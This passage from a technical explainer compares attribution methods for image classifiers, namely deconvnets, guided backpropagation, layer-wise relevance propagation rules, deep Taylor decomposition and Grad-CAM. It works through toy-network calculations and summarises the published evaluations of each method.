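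Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet block negative signals on the backward pass, so they can miss an input that raises the output by lowering a unit that lowers the output. The saturating function min(x, 1), computed as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), is the simplest case. At x = 0.5 its gradient is 1, but the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so both methods block it and assign x a value of 0. They assign 0 at every x, although x is the only input. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), which applies guided backpropagation to heart recordings, gives a common reason for blocking negative signals, which is that this leaves only the features that support the output. But as min(x, 1) shows, it can also remove features that support the output.

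### The small network under each rule

In the small network, the backward signals reaching the three hidden units are the output weights, (4, −1, 2) for class A and (3, −2, −1) for class B. At the input (2, 1), the first two units are active and the third is inactive. The weights from the two pixels to the hidden units are (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

For class A, the deconvnet sets the −1 to zero and keeps the other two signals, including the one at the silent third unit:

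4 · (1, −1) + 0 · (1, 1) + 2 · (−1, 1) = (2, −2)

Guided backpropagation also blocks the third unit:

4 · (1, −1) + 0 · (1, 1) + 0 · (−1, 1) = (4, −4)

For class B, only the first signal is positive, and its unit is active, so both methods give 3 · (1, −1) = (3, −3).

| | Class A | Class B | A, largest value scaled to 1 | B, largest value scaled to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −5) | (1, −5) | (0.6, −1) | (0.2, −1) |
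| Deconvnet | (2, −2) | (3, −3) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, −4) | (3, −3) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

After normalization, both methods give identical maps for the two classes, although the gradients differ. The second hidden unit lowers B's score twice as much as A's, but the backward ReLU removes this difference. The first unit's weights for the two classes are 4 and 3, and normalization removes that difference.

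The small network's weights were chosen to produce this result. If B's second output weight were 2 instead of −2, guided backpropagation would give (5, −1) for B, and the maps would no longer match. So the backward ReLU can erase the difference between two classes, but does not always do so.

Neither modified map describes how the score changes. If x₁ rises by 0.1, S_A rises by 0.3, but reading the maps as rates of change would give 0.2 for the deconvnet and 0.4 for guided backpropagation. The guided map is the gradient of 4h₁ + 2h₃, which is what S_A would be without its connection to the second hidden unit.

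For −S_A, the signals are (−4, 1, −2), and guided backpropagation gives (1, 1). Subtracting this from the map for S_A gives the gradient, (4, −4) − (1, 1) = (3, −5). So in a network with one hidden layer, guided backpropagation computes one part of the gradient and discards the other. This subtraction doesn't generally work with more layers, because each layer removes negative values before the next one can combine them.

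Because the small network has no pooling, the deconvnet calculates class A's map, (2, −2), without using the input (2, 1). It therefore gives class A the same map for every image, which illustrates the objection that Samek and colleagues raised.

### Does the choice of unit matter?

A real classifier has thousands of units, and the positive signals for a gazelle surely differ somewhat from those for a boat. But Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) warned early on, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, that this often makes no visible difference to the maps.

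They observed that every such map depends on both the choice of unit to explain and the information that the backward pass takes from the forward pass, namely the switches and the forward masks. Zeiler and Fergus had picked photographs that strongly activated the unit of interest, so each photograph was typical of the unit before the backward pass began. If a unit responds to dog faces, the selected photograph contains a dog's face, and a projection that merely redraws the photograph will also show one, even if it depends very little on the unit.

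Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the effect of the chosen unit from that of the switches and masks by keeping the switches and masks fixed and changing the unit. They started the backward pass at the most active unit, then at a random unit, then at a random positive mixture of all units in the layer. The maps barely changed, especially when the pass started in a deep layer. This held for the deconvnet, the plain gradient and their own method, DeSaliNet, which applies both ReLU rules as guided backpropagation does. They concluded that the maps characterize individual units poorly.

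Maps from a middle layer can also look selective because each unit there receives input from only part of the photograph. A unit's map is confined to that part, whatever the unit responds to, and its values fade towards the edges of that part. When Mahendran and Vedaldi brightened one such map, the spot that had looked focused spread over a much larger area.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested which rules make the pictures sharp, using all eight combinations of two pooling rules and four ReLU rules on a photograph of a fossil. Edges appeared only with the backward ReLU. Switches helped slightly, but combining the ReLU rules of backpropagation and the deconvnet gave a recognizable picture even when the backward pass ignored the switches and placed every value at the centre of its patch. They thought this picture arguably crisper than the deconvnet's. The result qualifies the earlier suspicion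 that the switches alone produce the structure.

The switches do contain a great deal of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the first network's output, together with the switches, the masks or both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone, and adding the masks to the switches reduced it by a further 15%. They compare this to the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Randomizing the strength of the waves but keeping their positions leaves the edges recognizable. Switches and masks likewise record where the network responded, but not how strongly.

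A map can depend little on the chosen unit and still locate the main object. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 photographs with hand-drawn outlines, using the maps to start a program that separates an object from its background. They measured the overlap as the area shared by the program's result and the true outline, divided by the area that the two cover together. With AlexNet, the prize-winning network of 2012, the results were:

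| Map | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% |
| Both ReLU rules (DeSaliNet) | 55.6% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% |
| The same blurred spot for every photograph | 46.3% |

The deconvnet barely did better than marking the same spot in every photograph. The much sharper DeSaliNet maps did no better than the grainy gradient, although Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that the segmentation program works better with diffuse maps. The network had been trained on fewer than half of the object categories, so the maps seem to locate whatever it treats as an object. This is useful for segmentation but does not explain why one class scored higher than another.

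The conclusion about units is less certain because it relies on comparing pictures by eye, as the praise for guided backpropagation did, and because the deconvnet pictures in *Salient deconvolutional networks* were less sharp than the original ones. They may have been less sharp because Zeiler and Fergus had used their own version of AlexNet, which Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain. The feature map that responded to grass also fits poorly with the idea that the unit hardly matters, since a map that only located the main object would have shown the foreground.

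By a later measure, however, the plain gradient is class-sensitive. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs and measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation.

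The two findings may be compatible. Two grainy maps can differ at almost every pixel and still have most of their bright pixels on the same object, so a viewer would see little change even when the pixel-by-pixel distance is large. The gradient would then be sensitive to class in its individual pixel values but much less so in the region it highlights.

Findings on deconvnets and guided backpropagation agree. Nie and colleagues found that each method's maps stayed almost the same whichever class was being explained, and a recent survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes both methods as high in resolution but not class-discriminative. Nie and colleagues also proved that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image in a simple network with random weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng,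 Sang and Xu, 2025) extended this result to a wider family of methods.

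## Layer-wise relevance propagation, from 2015

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which divides the class score for one image among its pixels so that the pixel values add up to the score. The values in a guided backpropagation map have no fixed relation to the score. Each LRP value is meant to show how much a pixel contributed to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to changes in that pixel.

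### Dividing the output layer by layer

The backward pass of LRP starts with the logit itself instead of the value 1. The logit is the relevance of the output unit. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, and each lower unit adds up what it receives. If nothing gets lost on the way, the relevance in every layer has the same total:

S = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (pixels)

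This requirement is called conservation. LRP passes relevance through the ReLU unchanged, so the ReLU has no backward rule of its own. Under most LRP rules, a unit that outputs zero needs no mask, because it contributes nothing to the layer above and so receives no relevance.

Conservation alone barely constrains which pixels a map marks as important. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that giving every pixel an equal share and giving everything to the first pixel both produce the right total. Bach and colleagues describe a less obvious failure that occurs even in a linear model. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to an output of 1. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the input that lowered the score appears as evidence for the class.

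Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, which different algorithms can satisfy with different results. What a map shows depends mostly on the rule for dividing each unit's relevance, and there are now many such rules.

### The basic rule and the epsilon rule

Let a_i be the output of a lower unit i and w_ij its weight to an upper unit j. Its contribution to the upper unit is z_ij = a_i w_ij. The upper unit's value before the ReLU, z_j, is the sum of these contributions plus the bias. The basic rule, also known as LRP-0 or LRP-z, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

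R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

The rule assumes that an input's share of the weighted sum is also its share of the unit's output after the ReLU. Bach and colleagues consider this sensible for activation functions that never decrease and that output zero when their input is zero.

In the small network, at the input (2, 1), the hidden units output 1, 3 and 0. They contribute 4, −3 and 0 to the logit of class A, which is 1, so their relevances are also 4, −3 and 0. The first hidden unit received 2 from the first pixel and −1 from the second, which sum to 1, so its relevance of 4 splits into 8 and −4. The second hidden unit received 2 and 1, so its relevance of −3 splits into −2 and −1. Adding these up gives

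(8 − 2, −4 − 1) = (6, −5),

which sums to the logit, as it should. These are also the values of gradient times input, and in ReLU networks this is no coincidence.

A bias breaks exact conservation. If a unit receives contributions of 3 and 2 and has a bias of −1, then z_j is 4. A relevance of 4 becomes 3 and 2 one layer down, so the total grows by 1. A positive bias makes the total shrink. One remedy is to leave the bias out of the denominator. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that relevance is then conserved from layer to layer, but the pixels also share the part of the output that came from the bias.

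A more serious problem arises when large contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 100 and −99, its value is 1, and a relevance of 1 turns into relevances of 100 and −99. Conservation still holds, but the map now contains huge values of opposite sign. The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

With ε = 1, the same unit passes on 50 and −49.5, which total 0.5 instead of 1 because the epsilon term absorbs the rest. A very small ε only prevents division by zero, whereas a very large one absorbs nearly all the relevance. Bach and colleagues show maps of photographs for both ε = 0.01 and ε = 100.

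Even a moderate ε can change the ranking of the pixels. In the small network, ε = 1 turns the map for class A from (6, −5) into (1.25, −1.375). The second pixel now has the larger absolute value, and the map sums to −0.125, although the logit is 1. Units with values near zero lose the largest share of their relevance. This can remove noise, but it can also remove a real contribution from a weakly active unit.

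### Separating positive and negative contributions

The alpha-beta rule avoids cancellation by dividing relevance among positive and negative contributions separately. Without biases, and with z⁺ for positive contributions and z⁻ for negative ones, it is

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻) R_j, with α − β = 1.

Each fraction sums to 1 over the lower units, and α − β = 1, so the total equals the unit's relevance. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with α + β = 1, so their β = −1 is β = 1 in later papers.) With α = 2 and β = 1, a unit with relevance 1 assigns 2 to a contribution of 100 and −1 to a contribution of −99. It would assign the same values if the contributions were 100 and −1. The values stay small because the rule does not depend on how large the negative contributions are relative to the positive ones.

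With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance. This rule, also called LRP-α₁β₀ or the z⁺-rule, has no free parameters. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes using it in every hidden layer as one of the default strategies in computer vision.

In the small network, only the first hidden unit contributes positively to class A, so it receives the whole logit of 1. Only the first pixel contributes positively to that hidden unit, so the map is (1, 0). The first hidden unit is also the only positive contributor to class B, so it receives the whole logit of −3, and the map is (−3, 0). After normalization by the largest absolute value, the two maps differ only in sign.

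The result for class B is also odd. The rule attributes the negative logit entirely to the first pixel, because only that pixel feeds a unit that raises the score, and attributes nothing to the unit that lowered it. The rule makes more sense for explaining what produced a positive output. *When Explanations Lie* (2020), by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, shows that in deep networks the positive-only rule makes maps nearly independent of the last layers.

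Experience with α and β depends on the network. In their 2017 review, Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but that α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer a possible reason. They prove that for an output relevance of 1 and a network of n layers, the relevance values span a range of at most

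2^(n−1) (1 + 2β)(1 + β)^(n−1) if β > 0, and at most 1 if β = 0.

For β = 1 and ten layers, the bound is about 786,000, though actual maps may stay far below it. With β = 0, the relevance values cannot grow.

A gentler way to favour positive contributions is the gamma rule, which enlarges positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and keeps the negative ones:

R_i = Σ_j a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺) · R_j

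When γ = 0, this is the basic rule, and as γ grows, it approaches the positive-only rule. For class A in the small network, γ = 1 gives (1.73, −0.73), which lies between (6, −5) and (1, 0). *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* recommends a larger γ, especially in the lower layers. A larger γ there makes maps more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values, which come from game theory and average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

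The gamma rule can still divide by zero. For class B, the first two hidden units contribute 3 and −6. With γ = 1, the positive contribution doubles to 6, so the sum is 0 and the rule is undefined. Binder and colleagues therefore assume in their proofs that γ is large enough for the positive contributions to outweigh the negative ones.

### Rules for the pixels

Hidden ReLU units never output negative values, but pixels can be negative after the usual preprocessing, and zero may stand for black or an average grey. Layer-wise relevance propagation therefore has several rules that apply only to the lowest layer.

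The w²-rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to the squared weights, w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj². The flat rule, which *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses in the lowest layers, gives every connected input the same share. Neither rule uses pixel values to divide the relevance, so neither can distinguish pixels by brightness within the area a filter covers. The resulting map is smoother and shows which area mattered.

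The z^B-rule uses the fact that pixel values have a lowest value l and a highest value h. It replaces each contribution with

z_ij − l w_ij⁺ − h w_ij⁻,

where w_ij⁻ is the negative part of the weight. A pixel with a positive weight thus counts by how far it lies above the minimum, and a pixel with a negative weight by how far it lies below the maximum. Suppose the pixels in the small network range from 0 to 2. The first hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂. At (2, 1), the first pixel counts as 2 and the second as −1 + 2 = 1, because the second pixel could have been brighter and would then have silenced the unit. The unit's relevance therefore splits two to one, with both shares positive. Under this rule a completely black pixel can receive relevance, which the basic rule rules out if black is 0.

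Bach and colleagues also obtained relevance for blank areas by rescaling handwritten digits to run from −1 for white to 1 for black, so that the background was not zero. Under the basic rule, the blank space at the top of a "4" then counted as evidence for "4" and against "9", because a "9" would have a stroke there. When they reversed the background pixels with the highest relevance in images of a "3", the network's score for "3" fell quickly and the image turned into an "8". This supports the map, at least for digits, where a missing stroke has an obvious meaning.

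### Different rules at different depths

The name LRP covers all of these rules. The small network shows how far apart their results can be:

| Rule | Class A (logit 1) | Class B (logit −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (6, −5) | (2, −5) |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (1.25, −1.375) | (0, −2.25) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (1.73, −0.73) | undefined |
| Positive-only | (1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| Basic above, positive-only below | (2, −1) | (−1, −2) |
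| Basic above, w² below | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

In every defined row except the epsilon rule's, the relevances sum exactly to the logit. Depending on the rule, the second pixel can be strong evidence against class A, weak evidence against it, irrelevant, or as important as the first pixel. Readers therefore can't tell what a heatmap shows if the paper reports only that it used LRP.

The last two rows are composite schemes, which use different rules at different depths. With the basic rule in the upper layer, the hidden units receive (4, −3, 0) for class A and (3, −6, 0) for class B, so the classes still differ after the first step. The positive-only rule in the lower layer then divides each unit's relevance without producing large values that cancel. The resulting maps, (2, −1) and (−1, −2), differ in more than their sign. The second pixel gets negative relevance because it feeds a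 hidden unit with negative relevance, even though the lower rule uses only positive contributions.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* describes the common version for image networks, which uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. Such combinations are often called LRP-CMP, but the rules used under that name vary. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), for example, LRP-CMP combines the basic, epsilon and gamma rules. A study of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the final layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

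Changing the scheme can also change what people learn about the same network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) examined a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The maps became much easier to interpret after a switch to LRP-CMP. In one man's photograph, baldness counted as evidence for the age groups 0–2 and 60+, and against 25–32. This finding is plausible and useful, but being easier to interpret does not make the new maps more faithful to the network.

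Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, observe that in composite schemes the basic rule in the upper layers can only strengthen or weaken each position of the last feature map. If this map has 8 by 8 positions, the choice of class to explain can rescale the picture on an 8 by 8 grid, while the positive-only rule largely determines the finer detail.

Whether a common argument for LRP holds also depends on the rule. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), LRP does not suffer from shattered gradients because it does not rely on gradients. This cannot be true of the basic rule, which produces the gradient multiplied by the input in every ReLU network. The argument is more reasonable for rules that limit cancellation, such as the positive-only rule.

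### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules largely by intuition, and Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive such rules from a principle. They started from the first-order Taylor expansion. Choose a root point x̃, an input similar to x at which the output f is zero. If f is linear between the two points, then

f(x) = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i),

and each term is the relevance of one pixel. A good root point for a photograph of a building would be the same photograph with only the building removed, so that the difference x − x̃ contains nothing else.

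A root point is hard to find for a whole network. The search takes a lot of computation and may fail, and the nearest root may look identical to the original photograph to a person. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the Taylor expansion to one unit at a time. It treats the relevance of an upper unit as a function of the units below, finds a root point of that function, and uses the terms of the expansion as the relevances that the unit passes down.

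The first hidden unit of the small network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how the rules follow. At (2, 1) its value is 1. Every point with x₁ = x₂ is a root, if one uses the slope from the active side of the ReLU. The weights are (1, −1), so the unit's value splits as follows:

| Root point | Input minus root | Shares of the two pixels | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | w² |
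| (1.33, 1.33) | (0.67, −0.33) | (0.67, 0.33) | z^B, pixels from 0 to 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Positive-only |
| (0.67, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.33) | (1.33, −0.33) | Gamma, γ = 1 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | Basic |

All five splits add up to 1. The w²-rule uses the nearest root. The positive-only rule keeps the pixels with negative weights fixed and shrinks the others. This guarantees a root without negative values, so the rule suits layers that follow a ReLU. The z^B-rule keeps the root within the permitted pixel range. Montavon and colleagues prove that these three rules conserve relevance and never produce negative values in a network with one hidden layer, biases of zero or less, and an output that sums the hidden units.

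They tested such a network, with 400 hidden units, on images of two handwritten digits side by side. One digit was always between 4 and 9, and the network had to output 100 if the other was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. All the methods placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. The w²-rule gave blurred maps that did not quite line up with the strokes. The z^B-rule's maps were also blurred, but they were complete and well aligned. The pixel values in these maps summed to the network's output, as the proofs predicted.

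In a deeper network, a hidden unit's relevance depends on everything above it, and there is no known simple formula for this dependence. Montavon and colleagues approximate it with a simplified model. In the version that requires no extra training, they assume that a unit's relevance equals its activation times a positive constant. The constant then cancels from the formulas, and the rules from the one-layer case apply to every layer.

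### The objections of Sixt and Landgraf

Sixt and Landgraf examined whether this theory is a good reason to trust LRP, as reviews had claimed. Their main objection concerns where the root points lie. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear patch as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that this restriction remains when the expansion is applied one layer at a time, even though each layer is simple on its own, because the relevance of a hidden unit depends on all the layers above it and is linear only where they are.

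The rules contain no step that keeps the root points inside this patch. Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots for a network with three layers of ten units, random weights and biases of zero or less, using 1,000 random inputs. They compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input, which must be equal within one patch. For every rule tested, the gradients differed at some of the roots, so those roots were outside the patch. Some roots gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so the step from root to input could not explain that output. This counterexample refutes a general guarantee that the roots stay inside the patch, but the network was untrained, so the experiment does not measure how large the errors are in a trained classifier.

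The assumption that the ratio of relevance to activation is constant also fails. In the small network, the positive-only rule gives the first hidden unit a relevance of 1 for class A at an activation of 1, so the ratio is 1. If x₂ rises from 1 to 1.1, the relevance falls to 0.5 and the activation to 0.9, so the ratio drops to about 0.56 even though no unit switches on or off.

Sixt and Landgraf also show that the theory is too permissive. If the root points stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root, which is close to gradient times input. Montavon and colleagues had wanted something more stable than the gradient, but in this case their more complicated procedure still relies on it.

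The relevance of an upper layer contains that layer's root point. If the root point moves with the input, the derivative of the relevance also contains the root point's rate of change. The theory barely restricts this rate, so one can choose it to produce any desired map. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify every explanation and therefore doesn't support any particular one.

Even if practitioners avoid such perverse root points and use only a handful of sensible rules, those rules need a separate justification. Montavon and colleagues originally selected them by the range of permitted inputs, which leaves many possible roots, as the five roots of a single unit show. A 2019 overview by Montavon and others recommends combining the basic, epsilon and gamma rules, and advises users to ask what kind of explanation people find most understandable. Sixt and Landgraf point out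 that this leaves the choice to the user, and contrast it with Shapley values, which are the only values that satisfy four stated axioms.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function does not fix the derivation either. The root point could then lie anywhere, but a network with n layers would involve derivatives up to the n-th order, and it is unclear how these would behave.

These objections undermine the derivation but do not show that any particular LRP map is wrong, since a rule can work well without a proof. Binder and colleagues cite consistently high faithfulness for LRP across several types of network. They also write that the theoretical reasons for this remain insufficiently understood, which is notable because Binder was one of LRP's inventors. Their own analysis, which does not use root points, treats each layer's rule as a matrix whose columns sum to 1 and derives bounds for the alpha-beta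 rule that do not depend on the size of the network's weights. They regard this independence as robustness and say it explains why LRP maps change so little when random weights replace the learned ones.

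## Grad-CAM, from 2016

Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer, usually the last, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation propagates its signal down to the pixels. Grad-CAM then enlarges the result to the size of the input image. Its maps are blurry because that layer often has only 14 by 14 positions, but they usually highlight different regions for different classes. Guided backpropagation maps barely change with the class.

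### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalizes an earlier method that works in only one type of network. Fully connected layers mix values from all positions, which makes it hard to trace a logit back to a place in the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, avoided this problem by changing the network. They replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average, followed by one linear layer. Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z the number of cells in a map, and w_k^c the weight that connects map k to class c. Without a bias, the logit is

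S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij.

The order of the two sums does not matter, so one can first combine the maps and then take the average:

M^c_ij = Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij, with S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij M^c_ij.

M^c is the class activation map, or CAM. Its cells average to the logit, so each cell shows an exact contribution, at least down to the last convolutional layer. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

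The new architecture made classification less accurate. The top-1 error, which counts only the network's top-ranked prediction, rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

To test localization, Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region with values above 20% of the map's maximum. With five guesses per image, the error of their modified GoogLeNet was 43.0% on the ImageNet validation set, compared with 50.6% for gradient maps of the original GoogLeNet. On the test set, a more elaborate way of choosing boxes reduced the error from 42.9% to 37.1%. This was close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes, but far from the 26.7% of a GoogLeNet trained with them.

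### From weights to averaged gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted such maps for existing networks, without changing or retraining them. Most networks have no single weight that connects a feature map to a class, so Grad-CAM uses the average gradient of the logit over the map instead:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

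L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges this small map to the size of the image by interpolation. The ReLU keeps only regions with a positive influence on the class score, since negative regions probably belong to other classes. Leaving out the ReLU raised the top-1 localization error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

Where global average pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps, Grad-CAM and CAM agree. The gradient is then w_k^c/Z in every cell, so its average is also w_k^c/Z, and

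L^c = ReLU(M^c/Z).

Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. At the last convolutional layer of these networks, the gradients that Grad-CAM averages within each channel are all equal, so averaging them doesn't lose any information. Each gradient is the channel's class weight multiplied by 1/Z, where Z is the number of positions in the feature map, and rescaling the map removes that factor.

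In other networks, such as VGG-16 with its three fully connected layers, Grad-CAM assumes that one weight per feature map suits every location. Both CAM and Grad-CAM also assume that a cell in a late layer corresponds to the image patch at the same relative position. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise, because its units respond to complex patterns such as object parts but still correspond to locations in the image.

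Grad-CAM can also explain outputs other than classes, such as a network's answers to questions about an image. For a photograph of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap.

Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. In an image of a cat beside a dog, the result for the class "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and ears but not the dog. Grad-CAM selects the region, and the detail within it comes from guided backpropagation, which depends very little on the class.

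### Localization and human studies

Selvaraju and colleagues repeated the box test with VGG-16, using a threshold of 15% of the maximum. The errors on the ImageNet validation set were:

| Map | Localization error, one guess | Localization error, five guesses | Classification error, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM, modified network | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

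A box counts as correct only if the class is also correct. Among images whose class the network got right on its first guess, the box was correct for about 62% with Grad-CAM, 64% with CAM and 56% with gradients. Grad-CAM's small advantage over CAM with one guess therefore comes from better classification rather than better maps. Its advantage over gradients does come from better maps, since both used the same network.

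In a second test, a map succeeded if its brightest point lay on the object or, for a class absent from the photograph, if the whole map was faint. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, a method that passes probabilities backward.

Good localization does not guarantee class-sensitive maps. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients reduced the localization error from 59.65% to 58.19%, even though taking absolute values discards the gradients' signs. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so a method can localize well by finding the main object.

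The Grad-CAM paper tested class sensitivity with photographs that contained two kinds of object. It showed 43 online workers a map for one of the two and asked which one it depicted. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with deconvnets and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so guided backpropagation gave the workers almost no information about the class. Guided Grad-CAM did better than guessing, but the workers still chose wrongly almost four times in ten.

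Another 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable from −2 to 2, with positive values favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Guided Grad-CAM helps people trust the better network. But guided backpropagation had almost the same effect, even though its maps show so little about the class, so the workers may have responded largely to how tidy each network's maps looked.

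To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of a photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus had done, and recorded how the class score changed. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between these changes and the map was highest for Grad-CAM, but still weak at 0.254. It was 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

The maps were more clearly useful in finding a fault in a data set. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. Its accuracy on new images was only 82%, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. This suggested a gender imbalance in the training pictures, which they could check by counting. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the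 same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

Grad-CAM can produce a convincing map for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The map for "boxer" still located the dog, although the probability of that class was about 10⁻²⁰. They present this as robustness to such alterations, but someone who saw only the map would not notice that the network had failed to recognize the dog.

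### One weight for a whole feature map

Suppose that the last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and that a linear layer without a bias computes the logit directly from all eight values. There is no pooling, so each cell has its own weight, which is also its gradient:

| Cell | Map 1: value and gradient | Map 2: value and gradient | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM | Gradient times value, summed over maps |
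|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, +1 | 0, +1 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 0, −1 | 0, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, −1 | 0, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0, −1 | 2, −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The average gradient is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5 for map 1 and (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 for map 2. Grad-CAM therefore gives the top left cell −0.5 · 4 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the bottom right cell 0.5 · 2 = 1. The top left cell adds 4 to the logit and the bottom right cell subtracts 2, for a total of 2, but Grad-CAM highlights only the bottom right cell.

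The error comes from the empty cells. Their gradients describe how the class score would change if a map's pattern appeared there, which it does not in this image. But the average counts each of them as much as the gradient at the one active cell.

Draelos and Carin propose HiResCAM, which multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

H^c_ij = Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A^k_ij) · A^k_ij

HiResCAM is gradient times input, with the last feature maps as the input. In the example it gives 4 and −2, as in the table's last column. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, the network computes the logit by adding up exactly these products and a bias. Draelos and Carin prove that in this case HiResCAM highlights only locations that raised the score. They give no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, where saturation can again make a gradient zero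 even though the feature matters.

They compared the methods on photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes and hand-drawn outlines. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, because the two methods give identical maps with it. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with the outlined objects, scoring 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. In a survey covering 250 pairs of maps, online workers also judged Grad-CAM's maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes.

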